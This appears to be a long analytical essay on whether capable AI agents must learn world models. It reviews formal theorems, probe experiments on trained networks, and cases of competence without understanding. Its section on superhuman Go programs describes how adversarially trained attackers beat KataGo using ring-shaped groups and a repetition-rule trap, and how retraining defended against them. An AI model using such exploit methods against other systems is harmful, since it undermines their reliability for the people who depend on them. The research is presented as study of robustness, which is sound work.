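Agents whose goals concern only the next step need no such model. Richens and colleagues prove in their second theorem that an agent can be perfect at every such goal while its choices place no limit on the probabilities of each action's results. It needs to know only which action gives the best chance of each result. If it brings milk and not tea, we can infer that milk works at least as well as tea, but milk might work nine times in ten or once in a hundred. The formal proof uses the extreme case in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then perfect whatever the probabilities are, so we can't infer anything about them from the choices.

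Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, connects this with the problem with the good regulator theorem. A constant response can be enough for immediate control but fail once the agent has to coordinate several steps. Longer goals require quantitative knowledge because the agent must compare courses of action. To choose between a month of warm milk and a call to the doctor, a manager has to know how well the milk works, not just that it works better than tea.

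A one-step agent may still know a good deal, because a large environment has many combinations of state and desired result, and the agent must know the best action for each. But it could please a resident at every moment without knowing how pleased she was.

### Random choices, averages and gaps

The agents in the 2025 theorem never act at random, always see the full state and meet the same standard on every goal. Several papers from 2026 relax these conditions, and some show where an agent can lack knowledge.

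Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the proof to agents that choose at random, as long as their failure rate is below one half. The method fails at one half because an agent that picks a button by coin toss achieves at least half the best possible success rate and reveals nothing. The guarantee is weaker for random agents. With fifty cups of milk that work half the time, and a failure rate of 0.1, the error may reach 0.12, compared with 0.075 for agents that don't choose at random. Cifuentes finds this reasonable, since randomness often lets an algorithm solve a problem with less insight. For example, the best-known random test for prime numbers relies on simpler mathematics than the efficient non-random test.

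Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that cannot see the full state, and admits that the result is somewhat counterintuitive. Even an agent to which every state looks the same must know the probabilities, because the goals concern the real states rather than what the agent observes. After pressing a button, the agent can act at random until it happens to have made all the required attempts, since it has no deadline. It may achieve the goal without ever finding out. He says that the result might not hold if the agent were penalised for taking too long. He adds that if the goals concerned only what the agent observes, it could achieve them perfectly without knowing the world behind its observations.

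Nayebi requires low average regret over a set of bets instead of success on every goal. When one side of a bet is much likelier than the other, backing the wrong side adds a lot of regret, so an agent with low average regret can't do it often. From this he derives a limit on the average error of the recovered model. One part of the limit shrinks as the number of attempts grows, but another part is always larger than the average regret. If the average regret is 0.1, the limit on average error therefore stays above 0.1, however many attempts the goals involve. Even when the average error is low, the model may contain no information about particular outcomes.

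Nayebi also shows that a perfect record on these bets would let an observer work out the effects of interventions but not, in general, the answers to counterfactual questions, such as whether the resident who fell after taking a sleeping tablet would have fallen anyway. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

Yamin and colleagues make this last point precise for an agent's memory. Their agent has to work out from experience what sort of environment it is in. If a situation looks the same in two environments but calls for different actions, a sufficiently good agent must remember something that tells the environments apart. How good it has to be depends on how much worse the wrong action is, how likely the agent is to ever reach the situation, and how far off the situation is, since later results count for less. If some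 action works well enough in both environments, the agent can succeed without remembering the difference.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue against the idea of an agent that is good at everything. They consider agents that act without randomness, based only on the current state and the goal. If such an agent is imperfect, then for any failure rate below 1 there is a goal, perhaps a very deep one, at which it does worse than that rate. The intuition is that small shortfalls compound. An agent that does 1 per cent worse than the best at one step reaches about 37 per cent of the best success rate when a goal repeats the step a hundred times, and under 1 per cent when it repeats it five hundred times. This doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues, who fix the maximum depth in advance, but it means that imperfect agents of this class can't approach perfect accuracy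 by keeping the same failure rate on ever deeper goals.

Lu and colleagues therefore assess the world model one transition at a time. If an agent does well on goals that isolate the effect of a single action in a single state, an examiner can accurately infer the probability of that transition from the agent's choices, whatever it gets wrong elsewhere. They argue that long tasks often depend on a few such steps, as buying something on a website depends on logging in. The model may be patchy in the sense used earlier, but it is guaranteed to be accurate for transitions where the agent does well on these goals. One weakness is that their procedure checks the agent against a reference value for the probability, so the examiner must already know the answer. This is a problem if the agent is supposed to understand the world better than the examiner does.

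### From ideal agents to a superintelligence

The definition of superintelligence compares a system with the best humans, while a failure rate compares it with the best achievable performance, so a superintelligence can still have a high failure rate. If humans reach 20 per cent of the best achievable success on some set of long goals and a superintelligence reaches 25 per cent, its failure rate is 0.75. The bound still gives a maximum error of 0.14 for a system that never acts at random, up from 0.075 previously, but Cifuentes's proof no longer applies to a system that does.

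To some extent, the proofs also assume what they set out to prove. The goals are bets about probabilities, so an agent that wins them has information about the probabilities. The definition by itself therefore implies a good deal of predictive knowledge, and the theorems add an account of how accuracy grows with success. A superintelligence would still have to win many such bets, because it would have to outperform people at forecasting and at planning under uncertainty. It is less clear how much knowledge ordinary tasks require. Richens and colleagues think that many other sets of simple tasks would support the same conclusion, but leave identifying them to future work.

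The proofs' assumptions about the environment are harder to defend. With forty residents, each either awake or asleep, the care home has at least $2^{40}$ states, about a trillion. It will almost never be in the same state twice, so a bet about fifty visits to one state doesn't describe anything the system will ever do. Coarser states, such as "this resident is awake", do recur, but what happens next may then depend on details they leave out, which the proof assumes isn't the case. The proof also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which stops being true as soon as a resident dies.

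The theorem about changed conditions covers agents that succeed without practice. A real system can also learn as it works, so a superintelligence might arrive at the home with a poor model and improve it by trying things out. Richens and colleagues expect some learning of this kind to be necessary wherever nobody can model the environment in advance. The system would then gain the knowledge, but perhaps only by making mistakes first.

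None of this makes it likely that a system could outperform humans at long and varied tasks using surface correlations alone. The proofs fail for rare events, untested distinctions and conditions that nobody has tried, which is where one would expect a very capable system to be wrong. Richens and colleagues also conclude that if success over long periods requires an accurate model, no agent can be reliably good at long tasks where the world is too complex or unpredictable to model. A superintelligence might therefore be only slightly better than people in such areas, which the word "almost" in its definition allows.

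### Which facts about people success requires

In these theorems, people are part of the environment. A system must learn whatever about them is useful for its tasks, as accurately as success requires. To run the care home for a year, the system needs a sound reaction model to predict who will complain about a later breakfast and who will refuse a new carer. These reactions are common, they affect everything the company measures, and different reactions call for different actions.

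Mrs Dunne's wish for the noisy room is different. Her silence may mean that she is happy at the back of the home, or that she misses the window and doesn't like to say so. As far as the company's records show, leaving her where she is works equally well in both cases, so by Yamin and colleagues' reasoning the system doesn't need to tell them apart. Cifuentes's point about observations also applies, because the system's goals concern what appears in the records, and it can meet those goals without knowing the reasons behind the records.

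This would change if the company sent a visitor every month to ask residents what they missed, and judged the system by their answers. The two explanations would then call for different actions, and a system that ignored the difference would score worse. But the company can only score the system on what Mrs Dunne misses if somebody can find that out. If nobody can, the task gives the system no incentive to learn it.

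The best reason to expect a superintelligence to know a great deal about what people want is that it would face far more tasks than running one home. It would have to outperform the best human mediators, biographers and salespeople, among others. Mrs Dunne's fondness for the window would affect what she said if another resident offered to swap rooms, or if the bus company moved her daughter's stop. To predict her well in all such situations, a system would need something that functioned much like a preference model. The argument covers wants that eventually affect something the system has to predict or bring about. It doesn't cover a wish that someone never voices or acts on, and it gives little assurance about what people would want if they knew more, because the theorems don't guarantee that an agent can answer counterfactual questions.

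These guarantees are especially likely to miss people with unusual needs. If a system served 999 of a thousand residents perfectly and failed the other one completely, its average regret would be only 0.001. Single, irreversible events are also a problem, because nobody can send Mr Hale home fifty times to see how often he is glad of it. The system would have to judge from other people who went home and how closely he resembles them, and none of these theorems guarantees that its judgement about him would be correct.

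## Tests for world models in trained systems

The theorems apply to agents that meet a set standard on a range of goals, and nobody can check a real system on every goal. Researchers therefore also test trained networks directly. They mostly use small networks and simple worlds, such as a board game or the streets of Manhattan, where they can compare what the network has learned with the right answer.

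### Why good prediction might require understanding

In March 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. He was answering the suggestion that a program trained to predict human writing could never do better than humans. In his view, a good enough program could extrapolate from ordinary people to predict what an exceptionally wise and able person would do, even if no such person existed.

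Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists numbers, each followed by its two prime factors, and one line reads "3127, 53, 59". The writer only had to multiply 53 by 59, but a program predicting what comes after 3127 has to factor it. So the task keeps rewarding greater skill even after the program has matched the people who wrote the text.

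Some readers replied in the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that little follows from this about real programs. One points out that a perfect predictor would have to factor the enormous numbers that protect encrypted messages. Another says that what a training objective rewards "in principle tells you very little about what the system will do". Yudkowsky answers that he only meant to rebut the claim that a program trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote the text. His example rebuts that claim, but it doesn't show that training will produce a more capable program.

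Yudkowsky also calls a text the shadow of its writer's thoughts, and his example of the physics professor illustrates this. Connor Blake, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks how we know the shadow contains enough information. If two people with different thoughts would always write the same words, no program could learn to tell their thoughts apart by predicting those words.

A more damaging objection is that very different inner processes can produce equally good predictions. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give an extreme example in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. Two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and a thousand rows until it is full, and any column with space left is a legal move. A program that picks a column at random, with no record of the board, will name a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

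Vafa and colleagues also prove that a program has recovered all the rules of such a world if it allows exactly the right next moves after every possible sequence of moves. So for worlds of this kind, Sutskever's argument holds if prediction is perfect. It can fail badly if prediction is only nearly perfect, which is the best real systems achieve. To find out what these systems have learned, researchers need to look inside them or test them on something other than their usual task.

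### What a probe can show

As a network processes a sequence, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations. A probe is a second, much simpler program that researchers train to read some fact from those numbers, such as where a taxi is. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\hat{x} = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_nh_n + b.$$

Here $h_1, \dots, h_n$ are the activations and $\hat{x}$ is the probe's estimate. The researchers choose the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$ to make the estimates as accurate as possible, then test the probe on new cases. They often report $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than always guessing the average.

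A successful probe shows that a network's activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. A complicated probe may also do some of the computation itself. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) adds that if a probe can read several different descriptions of the world from the same activations, it can't show which one the network relies on. Researchers can get better evidence by changing the activations and checking whether the network's output changes to match.

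### Othello

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any enemy discs they trap in a line. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on the moves of about 20 million randomly generated games. The training data listed only the squares played and included no board or rules. After training, the move the network rated most likely was illegal about 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. It did almost as well when the researchers left a quarter of all possible games out of the training data, so it hadn't simply memorised games.

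Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong, but a slightly more complex probe got only 1.7 per cent wrong. When the researchers changed the activations so that the probe detected a different disc on one square, the network mostly switched to moves that were legal on the altered board. This is good evidence that the network was using the information about the board to choose its moves.

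In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg (2023) found that the earlier linear probes had done badly because they were trained to classify discs as black or white, whereas the network represented whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. When they trained linear probes to make that distinction instead, accuracy rose above 99 per cent.

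The 2024 LessWrong post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* reports that the network works out the board using many local rules rather than a general procedure. One such rule might cover only what happens to one square after a move in a particular corner, whereas a human player applies the same rule about trapped discs everywhere. This is compatible with the earlier findings, because a large enough collection of local rules can produce a nearly correct board. But relying on local rules makes the network more likely to fail in positions they don't cover.

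How well a network's learned rules cover the game depends on its training. Vafa and colleagues (2024) compared the network trained on random games with one trained on championship games. The two did about equally well on the older tests. But when different openings led to the same board, the championship network usually failed to treat them alike. It also broke down immediately when the researchers forced unexpected moves on it, while the network trained on random games kept playing almost perfectly.

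In the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues retrained Othello networks to output the whole board. The networks often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. They seemed to have kept what they needed to choose a legal move and lost some of the rest. They had still learned a good deal about the board, since training on the game beforehand raised one network's accuracy on a new task, judging which colour had more discs, from 75 to 96 per cent.

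### Taxi routes in Manhattan

For their main experiment in 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained networks on directions for taxi journeys between real pick-up and drop-off points in Manhattan. Each training example contained a starting point and a destination, followed by a list of compass directions. They trained one network on the shortest routes, another on routes that would be shortest if some streets were slower or faster, and a third on random routes. The training data did not include the street map itself, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street.

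All three networks gave valid directions for 96 to 99 per cent of new journeys. The network trained on the shortest routes found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time. Linear probes also recovered a taxi's current intersection from the activations in more than 90 per cent of cases.

Vafa and colleagues then looked at pairs of routes that reached the same corner on the way to the same destination. Any valid continuation of one route is also valid for the other. On a measure of whether the networks' predictions reflected this, where the true map scores 1, the shortest-route network scored 0.10 and the random-route network 0.50. The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the random-route network's directions, and the result contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional mistakes could not explain these flaws, because adding errors at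 the same rate to correct directions produced a map much closer to the real one.

Finally, the researchers forced detours by replacing some of the networks' turns with other legal ones that left a route open to the destination. The table gives the percentage of journeys that the networks still completed with valid directions.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
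|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest under varied conditions | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The first two rows support the way people often read this study, as proof that a network can give excellent directions without really understanding the city. But the strange map came from the random-route network, which handled detours very well, so an incoherent map doesn't by itself mean that a system will fail in practice. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the network in the middle row was just as large. The random-route network was trained on about three times as many journeys as that one, including journeys through places where no sensible driver would go. A system that learned to run a care home from the records of well-managed nights would be more like the shortest-route network.

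Language models had similar trouble with small logic puzzles about seating. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues determined the full seating plan. But when two different sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it often gave different answers for each set about which further clues were possible, and it scored only 0.21 on the same measure. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this result doesn't show how today's models would do.

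### Planetary orbits

The 2025 study takes its question from the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to much else:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $F$ is the force between two bodies, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the simulated orbits of 10 million solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They wanted to know whether it had got as far as Newton.

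The researchers retrained the network on a small number of correct forces and had it predict the rest. A network that already represented masses and distances in a usable way should have needed few examples, but its predictions were poor. They then gave it more examples and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all nonsensical. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which leaves out distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time, so the examples were sufficient.

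Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet, along with the force on it at ten of them, and asked for the remaining values without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor, even though all three models had surely read about Newton's law many times. The models may just not have recognised that the law applied.

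Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the original network's failure to its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token. At the start of training, the network had no information about which intervals were close together. A linear probe for position reached an $R^2$ of only 0.86, and a network can't work out a force that depends on distance if it represents positions poorly.

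When Liu and colleagues gave a network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, each prediction became part of the input for the next, so small errors built up until the planet fell into the sun or flew off into space. Adding small random errors to the training inputs largely fixed this, because the network learned to predict well from imperfect data. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, following the AI researcher Yann LeCun, raises the same worry about language models. A program that wrongly writes that a queen has been captured will go on to analyse a chess game without the queen.

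It still didn't learn Newton's method until they limited how much of the past it could see. A planet's last two positions are enough to calculate the next one approximately:

$$\vec r_{t+\Delta t} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-\Delta t} - \frac{GM}{|\vec r_t|^3}\,\vec r_t\,\Delta t^2.$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of a sun of mass $M$. When the network was given only two positions, linear probes recovered the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.999. When it was given a hundred, the $R^2$ for the force fell to about 0.9, while the probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly. The network now seemed to be fitting a curve to the whole orbit and extending it, as Kepler might have done.

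The Keplerian network also made better predictions, because fitting a curve to many points makes it less sensitive to errors in any one of them. This is a problem for Sutskever's argument, because training that rewards only accurate prediction of ordinary orbits would favour the network with the less fundamental model. Newton's method should predict better if something unusual happens, such as a passing star pulling the planet off its ellipse, but this is speculation that Liu and colleagues did not test. They also made the task easier by giving every sun the same mass, so the force depended only on distance. Their probes show that the two-position network contained information about the force, but don't show whether the network used it.

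### Simulators and unfamiliar games

A system may also fail to use a perfect world model when it has one. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that process text and images. Each model had an exact copy of its environment, where it could try a move and see the result before acting. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in, moving objects with a robot arm and pushing boxes around a maze.

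Few models gained anything from being able to try moves in the copy first. GPT-5 used the copy in about a fifth of its tasks, and its average success rate rose from 47 to 48 per cent. The largest average gain for any model was two percentage points. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick used the copy almost every time, and its success rate fell from 35 to 27 per cent. Making the models try every move in the copy first lowered the average further. They often simulated again and again without making progress. The copy did help GPT-5 on the frozen lake, where its success rate rose from 77 to 89 per cent.

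Qian and colleagues conclude that the models were bad at deciding when to simulate and what to do with the results. This is consistent with Richens and colleagues' point that an agent need not plan with the information its choices reveal. However, Qian's study covered no model newer than GPT-5, released in August 2025, and none from Anthropic or Google. The models also had not been trained to use a simulation tool, and the researchers think such training would help.

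Other researchers give a system no such copy and make it work out the environment for itself. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a system into small, unfamiliar interactive environments, where it must learn how things work from its own moves. Humans can solve all of them. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the leading AI systems scored below 1 per cent when the test came out in March 2026. Launch scores date quickly, so this result doesn't establish a limit on later systems.

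### Shallow models, patchy models and improvement

Little of this evidence fits the idea that trained networks have no world model. The Othello network used an internal representation of the board, and the network trained on random routes could find its way after dozens of wrong turns. The failures look more like those of a patchy model, with gaps that tend to be in situations the training didn't cover. Networks trained only on sensible routes or good play failed as soon as they were forced to make unusual turns or moves.

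The evidence is less clear on whether greater capability closes the gaps. In the taxi and Othello studies, the networks that did well had been trained on more varied examples, and in the orbit study the researchers obtained Newton's method by restricting the information available to the network. None of these results shows that a better predictor will learn the deeper structure by itself. Sutskever, who had argued in 2023 that good prediction means understanding, told Patel in November 2025 that AI models generalise dramatically worse than people do.

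A system could also make up for gaps by learning on the spot, as ARC-AGI-3 requires. If it could quickly work out how a new environment behaves, it wouldn't need to have met every situation in training. But the games in that test are small, and a wrong move does little harm. In a care home, nobody should let a system try some of the actions it would learn most from.

The orbit study gives another reason for caution in modelling people. A system could predict a resident's remarks very well by extrapolating from his habits, much as the Keplerian network extrapolated an ellipse. If Mr Hale mentioned his house less every month, such a system would correctly predict that he would soon stop. It would have much less basis for predicting his response if a visiting nurse offered to take him home.

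## Examples of competence without understanding

A process shows competence without understanding when it reliably succeeds at a task but lacks the understanding a human would need to do it. The network that predicted orbits without Newton's law may be an example. Writers on AI cite several others, some much older than computers, though one of the most popular is partly a myth.

### Natural selection

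Natural selection produced eyes without any understanding of how lenses bend light, which an engineer would need to build one. In each generation, animals that happen to see slightly better than others tend to leave more offspring, and the offspring inherit the better eyesight. A flat patch of light-sensitive cells can deepen into a cup, which shows roughly where light comes from. If the opening narrows, the cup forms a dim image, and clear tissue across the opening can thicken into a lens. At each stage, the new eye only has to work better than the previous one.

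Natural selection's lack of understanding shows in the human retina. Its nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave the eye through a hole, which creates a blind spot. An octopus has no blind spot because its fibres run behind the cells. An engineer could sketch that layout for us, but selection can't reach it because the generations in between would have worse eyes. Selection also can't prepare animals for new conditions. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which used to lead them to the sea but now often leads them towards hotel lights.

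More selection would produce better eyes but no foresight. Selection might eventually change the turtles' behaviour, after many had died. A superintelligence could hardly work this way, because it would have to outperform humans at tasks that allow only one attempt, such as negotiating a treaty. It could practise in a simulation, but then it would have a world model.

Natural selection also produced human brains, which understand optics, so a process without understanding can make something that has it. This fits Dennett's view that comprehension is built out of competences. Gradient descent doesn't understand anything either, but that doesn't settle whether the language model it trains understands anything.

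### The digger wasp

A female digger wasp paralyses a cricket and drags it to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves it at the entrance, goes inside as if to check the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. In a version of the story that the engineer Dean Wooldridge published in 1963, an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside. She drags it back to the entrance and checks the burrow again. The experimenter once repeated this forty times with the same result. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous as an example of behaviour that looks intelligent but is purely mechanical.

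*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported the forty repetitions in 1879. Fabre also tested another colony of the same species, where the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after a few attempts. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham found a wasp that did the same after they had moved her prey four times. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, although the book he probably used mentions it in the same paragraph as Fabre's.

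In 1985 Jane Brockmann published the most thorough test that Keijzer describes. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to up to fifteen different places in turn. Twelve wasps repeated the visit every time, ten broke the pattern and pulled the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four didn't finish for other reasons.

The visit may also have a purpose. Walter Teschner, who studied related wasps in the 1950s, noticed that some use the visit to turn round, so that they come out facing their prey. To skip it, they would have to learn another way to turn. Brockmann thought the repetition was useful because prey can get stuck in the burrow if a wasp pulls it in backwards. Wasps of another species can inspect several nests and remember for a day or more how much food each needs.

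So the test reveals a rigid routine in some wasps but not in others of the same species, and it reveals little about what else a wasp can do. People who collect odd failures of AI systems can make the same mistakes as the people who retold this story, by overlooking the cases where the system succeeded or failing to notice that the behaviour serves a purpose.

### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s a horse in Berlin called Hans answered sums by tapping his hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher, believed he had taught Hans arithmetic, and a commission that examined the horse in 1904 found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask questions they didn't know the answers to, and Hans usually got them wrong. He also did badly when he couldn't see the questioner. Pfungst worked out that people leaned forward very slightly to watch the hoof and straightened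 up when the taps reached the right number, without realising it. Hans had learned to stop tapping when they straightened up.

Hans was skilled at reading people and picked up signals that the commission had missed. A simple model of how his questioners reacted worked as well as knowing arithmetic, as long as the questioner knew the answer. More practice would have helped him read fainter signals without teaching him to add, so his ignorance of arithmetic would have been harder to detect. He would have had a reason to learn arithmetic only if his rewards had depended on sums that nobody watching could do.

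Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was responding to unintentional cues from people who knew the answer. A language model that learns from human ratings is in a similar position when the raters already have an answer in mind. But models also learn from automatic checks, which don't depend on what a rater expects. A superintelligence would therefore be most likely to resemble Hans in subjects where people's reactions are the only available sign of a right answer.

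### Superhuman Go programs

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learned mainly by playing against itself. It searches through possible continuations using a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, and 64 visits per move are enough to make recent versions superhuman.

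Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program purely to beat KataGo. This attacker trained against fixed copies of KataGo and could check how its network would respond to any position, but had no access to the network's internal numbers. The first attacker got KataGo to end the game too early, which the researchers blocked with an extra rule. The next attacker exploited a more serious weakness by getting KataGo to form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounding the ring and capturing it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

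The attacker won 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than any human, yet the attacker loses to amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned the method by studying the attacker's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 per cent of the time without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional win almost every game. Other people have since used the method against several other leading programs.

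In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about later research on the problem, KataGo's developer attributes it to a lack of training examples. Ring-shaped groups are rare in the games KataGo plays against itself, and what it learns about ordinary fights doesn't carry over well enough. A human novice, by contrast, can learn the defence from a short explanation.

From December 2022, the KataGo team started a small share of training games from positions that contained such rings. KataGo soon stopped losing to the original attacker, but researchers then trained new attackers that used slightly different rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried two more defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo trained against it. They also built a Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind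 of network, in case KataGo's design was to blame. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues and one figure from *Beyond the Board*.

| Program | Visits per move | Games lost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | 65% |
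| KataGo, December 2023, trained on rings | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The table shows that search helps but doesn't solve the problem. At 10 million visits, KataGo can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, and it still lost most of its games. The table doesn't rank the defences, because the attackers differ from row to row.

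Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness that doesn't involve rings. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could then capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. This attack beat the December 2023 version in 91 per cent of games at 512 visits. According to KataGo's developer, similar shapes are common in normal games and the rule almost never matters in them. The network's predictions for these positions stay the same whichever version of the rule is in force.

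Greater playing strength did not eliminate the weakness. An early KataGo had already beaten another superhuman program, and the 2022 version that lost to the attacker had about thirty times as much training. Training against a known attack works, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might eliminate the weakness. In their nine rounds, however, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. The newest network they tested dates from May 2024, so their results don't show how often today's KataGo would lose.

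### Potemkin understanding

A teacher assumes that a student who correctly defines a haiku can also recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this assumption works because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. A student who believes that the middle line has eight syllables will define haiku incorrectly and also write bad ones. Language models may misunderstand in ways that no human does, so an exam designed for humans might not reveal these misunderstandings.

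Their formal version treats an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that marks each relevant statement or example as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is $f^*$. A keystone is a minimal set of questions $S$ such that, for every interpretation a human might hold,

$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = f^*.$$

A model has Potemkin understanding if it gets every question in $S$ right even though $f \neq f^*$. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were supposedly just house fronts with nothing behind them.

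Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as their keystones, asking seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94 per cent of the time. But when a model had defined a concept correctly, it failed 40 per cent of the time when asked to produce an example, and equally often when asked to edit one. The researchers report a failure rate of 0.55 for recognising examples, on a scale where 1 means no better than tossing a coin, so the models misjudged a little over a quarter of the examples. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then acknowledged that the word didn't rhyme.

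The researchers also asked models to produce an example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, to judge whether the example fitted the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about a third of the time, while o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did so less than 2 per cent of the time. In another test, each model wrote new questions related to one it had answered correctly, then answered them and graded the answers. o3-mini did worse on this test, giving the wrong grade in about a third of cases, compared with just under a quarter for GPT-4o.

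Defining a concept may be too easy a test of understanding, since many students can recite a formula they can't use. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore tried a stricter test, in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly before they credited it with understanding. Models that passed did only modestly better on further examples. To the objection that people might fail the same tasks, the researchers reply with examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, but scores from people who took the same test would be more convincing.

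Some of the failures may also have a more mundane explanation. A language model has never heard a word spoken, and someone deaf from birth might define rhyme perfectly but misjudge which words rhyme. But this can't explain the mistakes in game theory, or why GPT-4o recognised that its own word didn't rhyme.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Two works from 2026 suggest that similar problems remain, although neither repeats the original test on newer models. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) finds that models can tell when a term appears in the wrong context, but can't reliably judge a definition when the context is right, and have trouble noticing when a definition is incomplete. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, compares Potemkin understanding with earlier findings. In one, GPT-4 decoded a simple code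 correctly 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. Models trained to reason do much better on tasks like this, but their accuracy still depends on how likely the answer is as text.

### Three readings for a superintelligence

These gaps may disappear as AI systems improve. The improvement in reasoning models supports this view, though o3-mini's poor grading counts against it. The definition of superintelligence also supports it, because a system that misapplied a quarter of the concepts it could define would be unlikely to outperform the best humans at almost everything. The failures Mancoridis and colleagues found would therefore have to become much rarer before anyone could call a system superintelligent.

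That argument doesn't cover rare failures. A second interpretation is that gaps will persist in situations that rarely come up in training or testing. The best evidence for this is from Go, where KataGo was already far better than any human and still had such a gap. The theorems about capable agents also support this interpretation, since their guarantees are weakest for rare events.

But KataGo is a narrow program that can't think about why it lost. A human who lost a ring of stones would wonder what had gone wrong, and a superintelligence could go further by attacking copies of itself to find its own weaknesses. The Go experiments don't rule out that this would work, although KataGo was still vulnerable after nine rounds of something similar. It would also be harder in most of life than in Go, because a system that misjudges an unusual person may never find out, whereas a Go player who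 misjudges a position finds out by losing.

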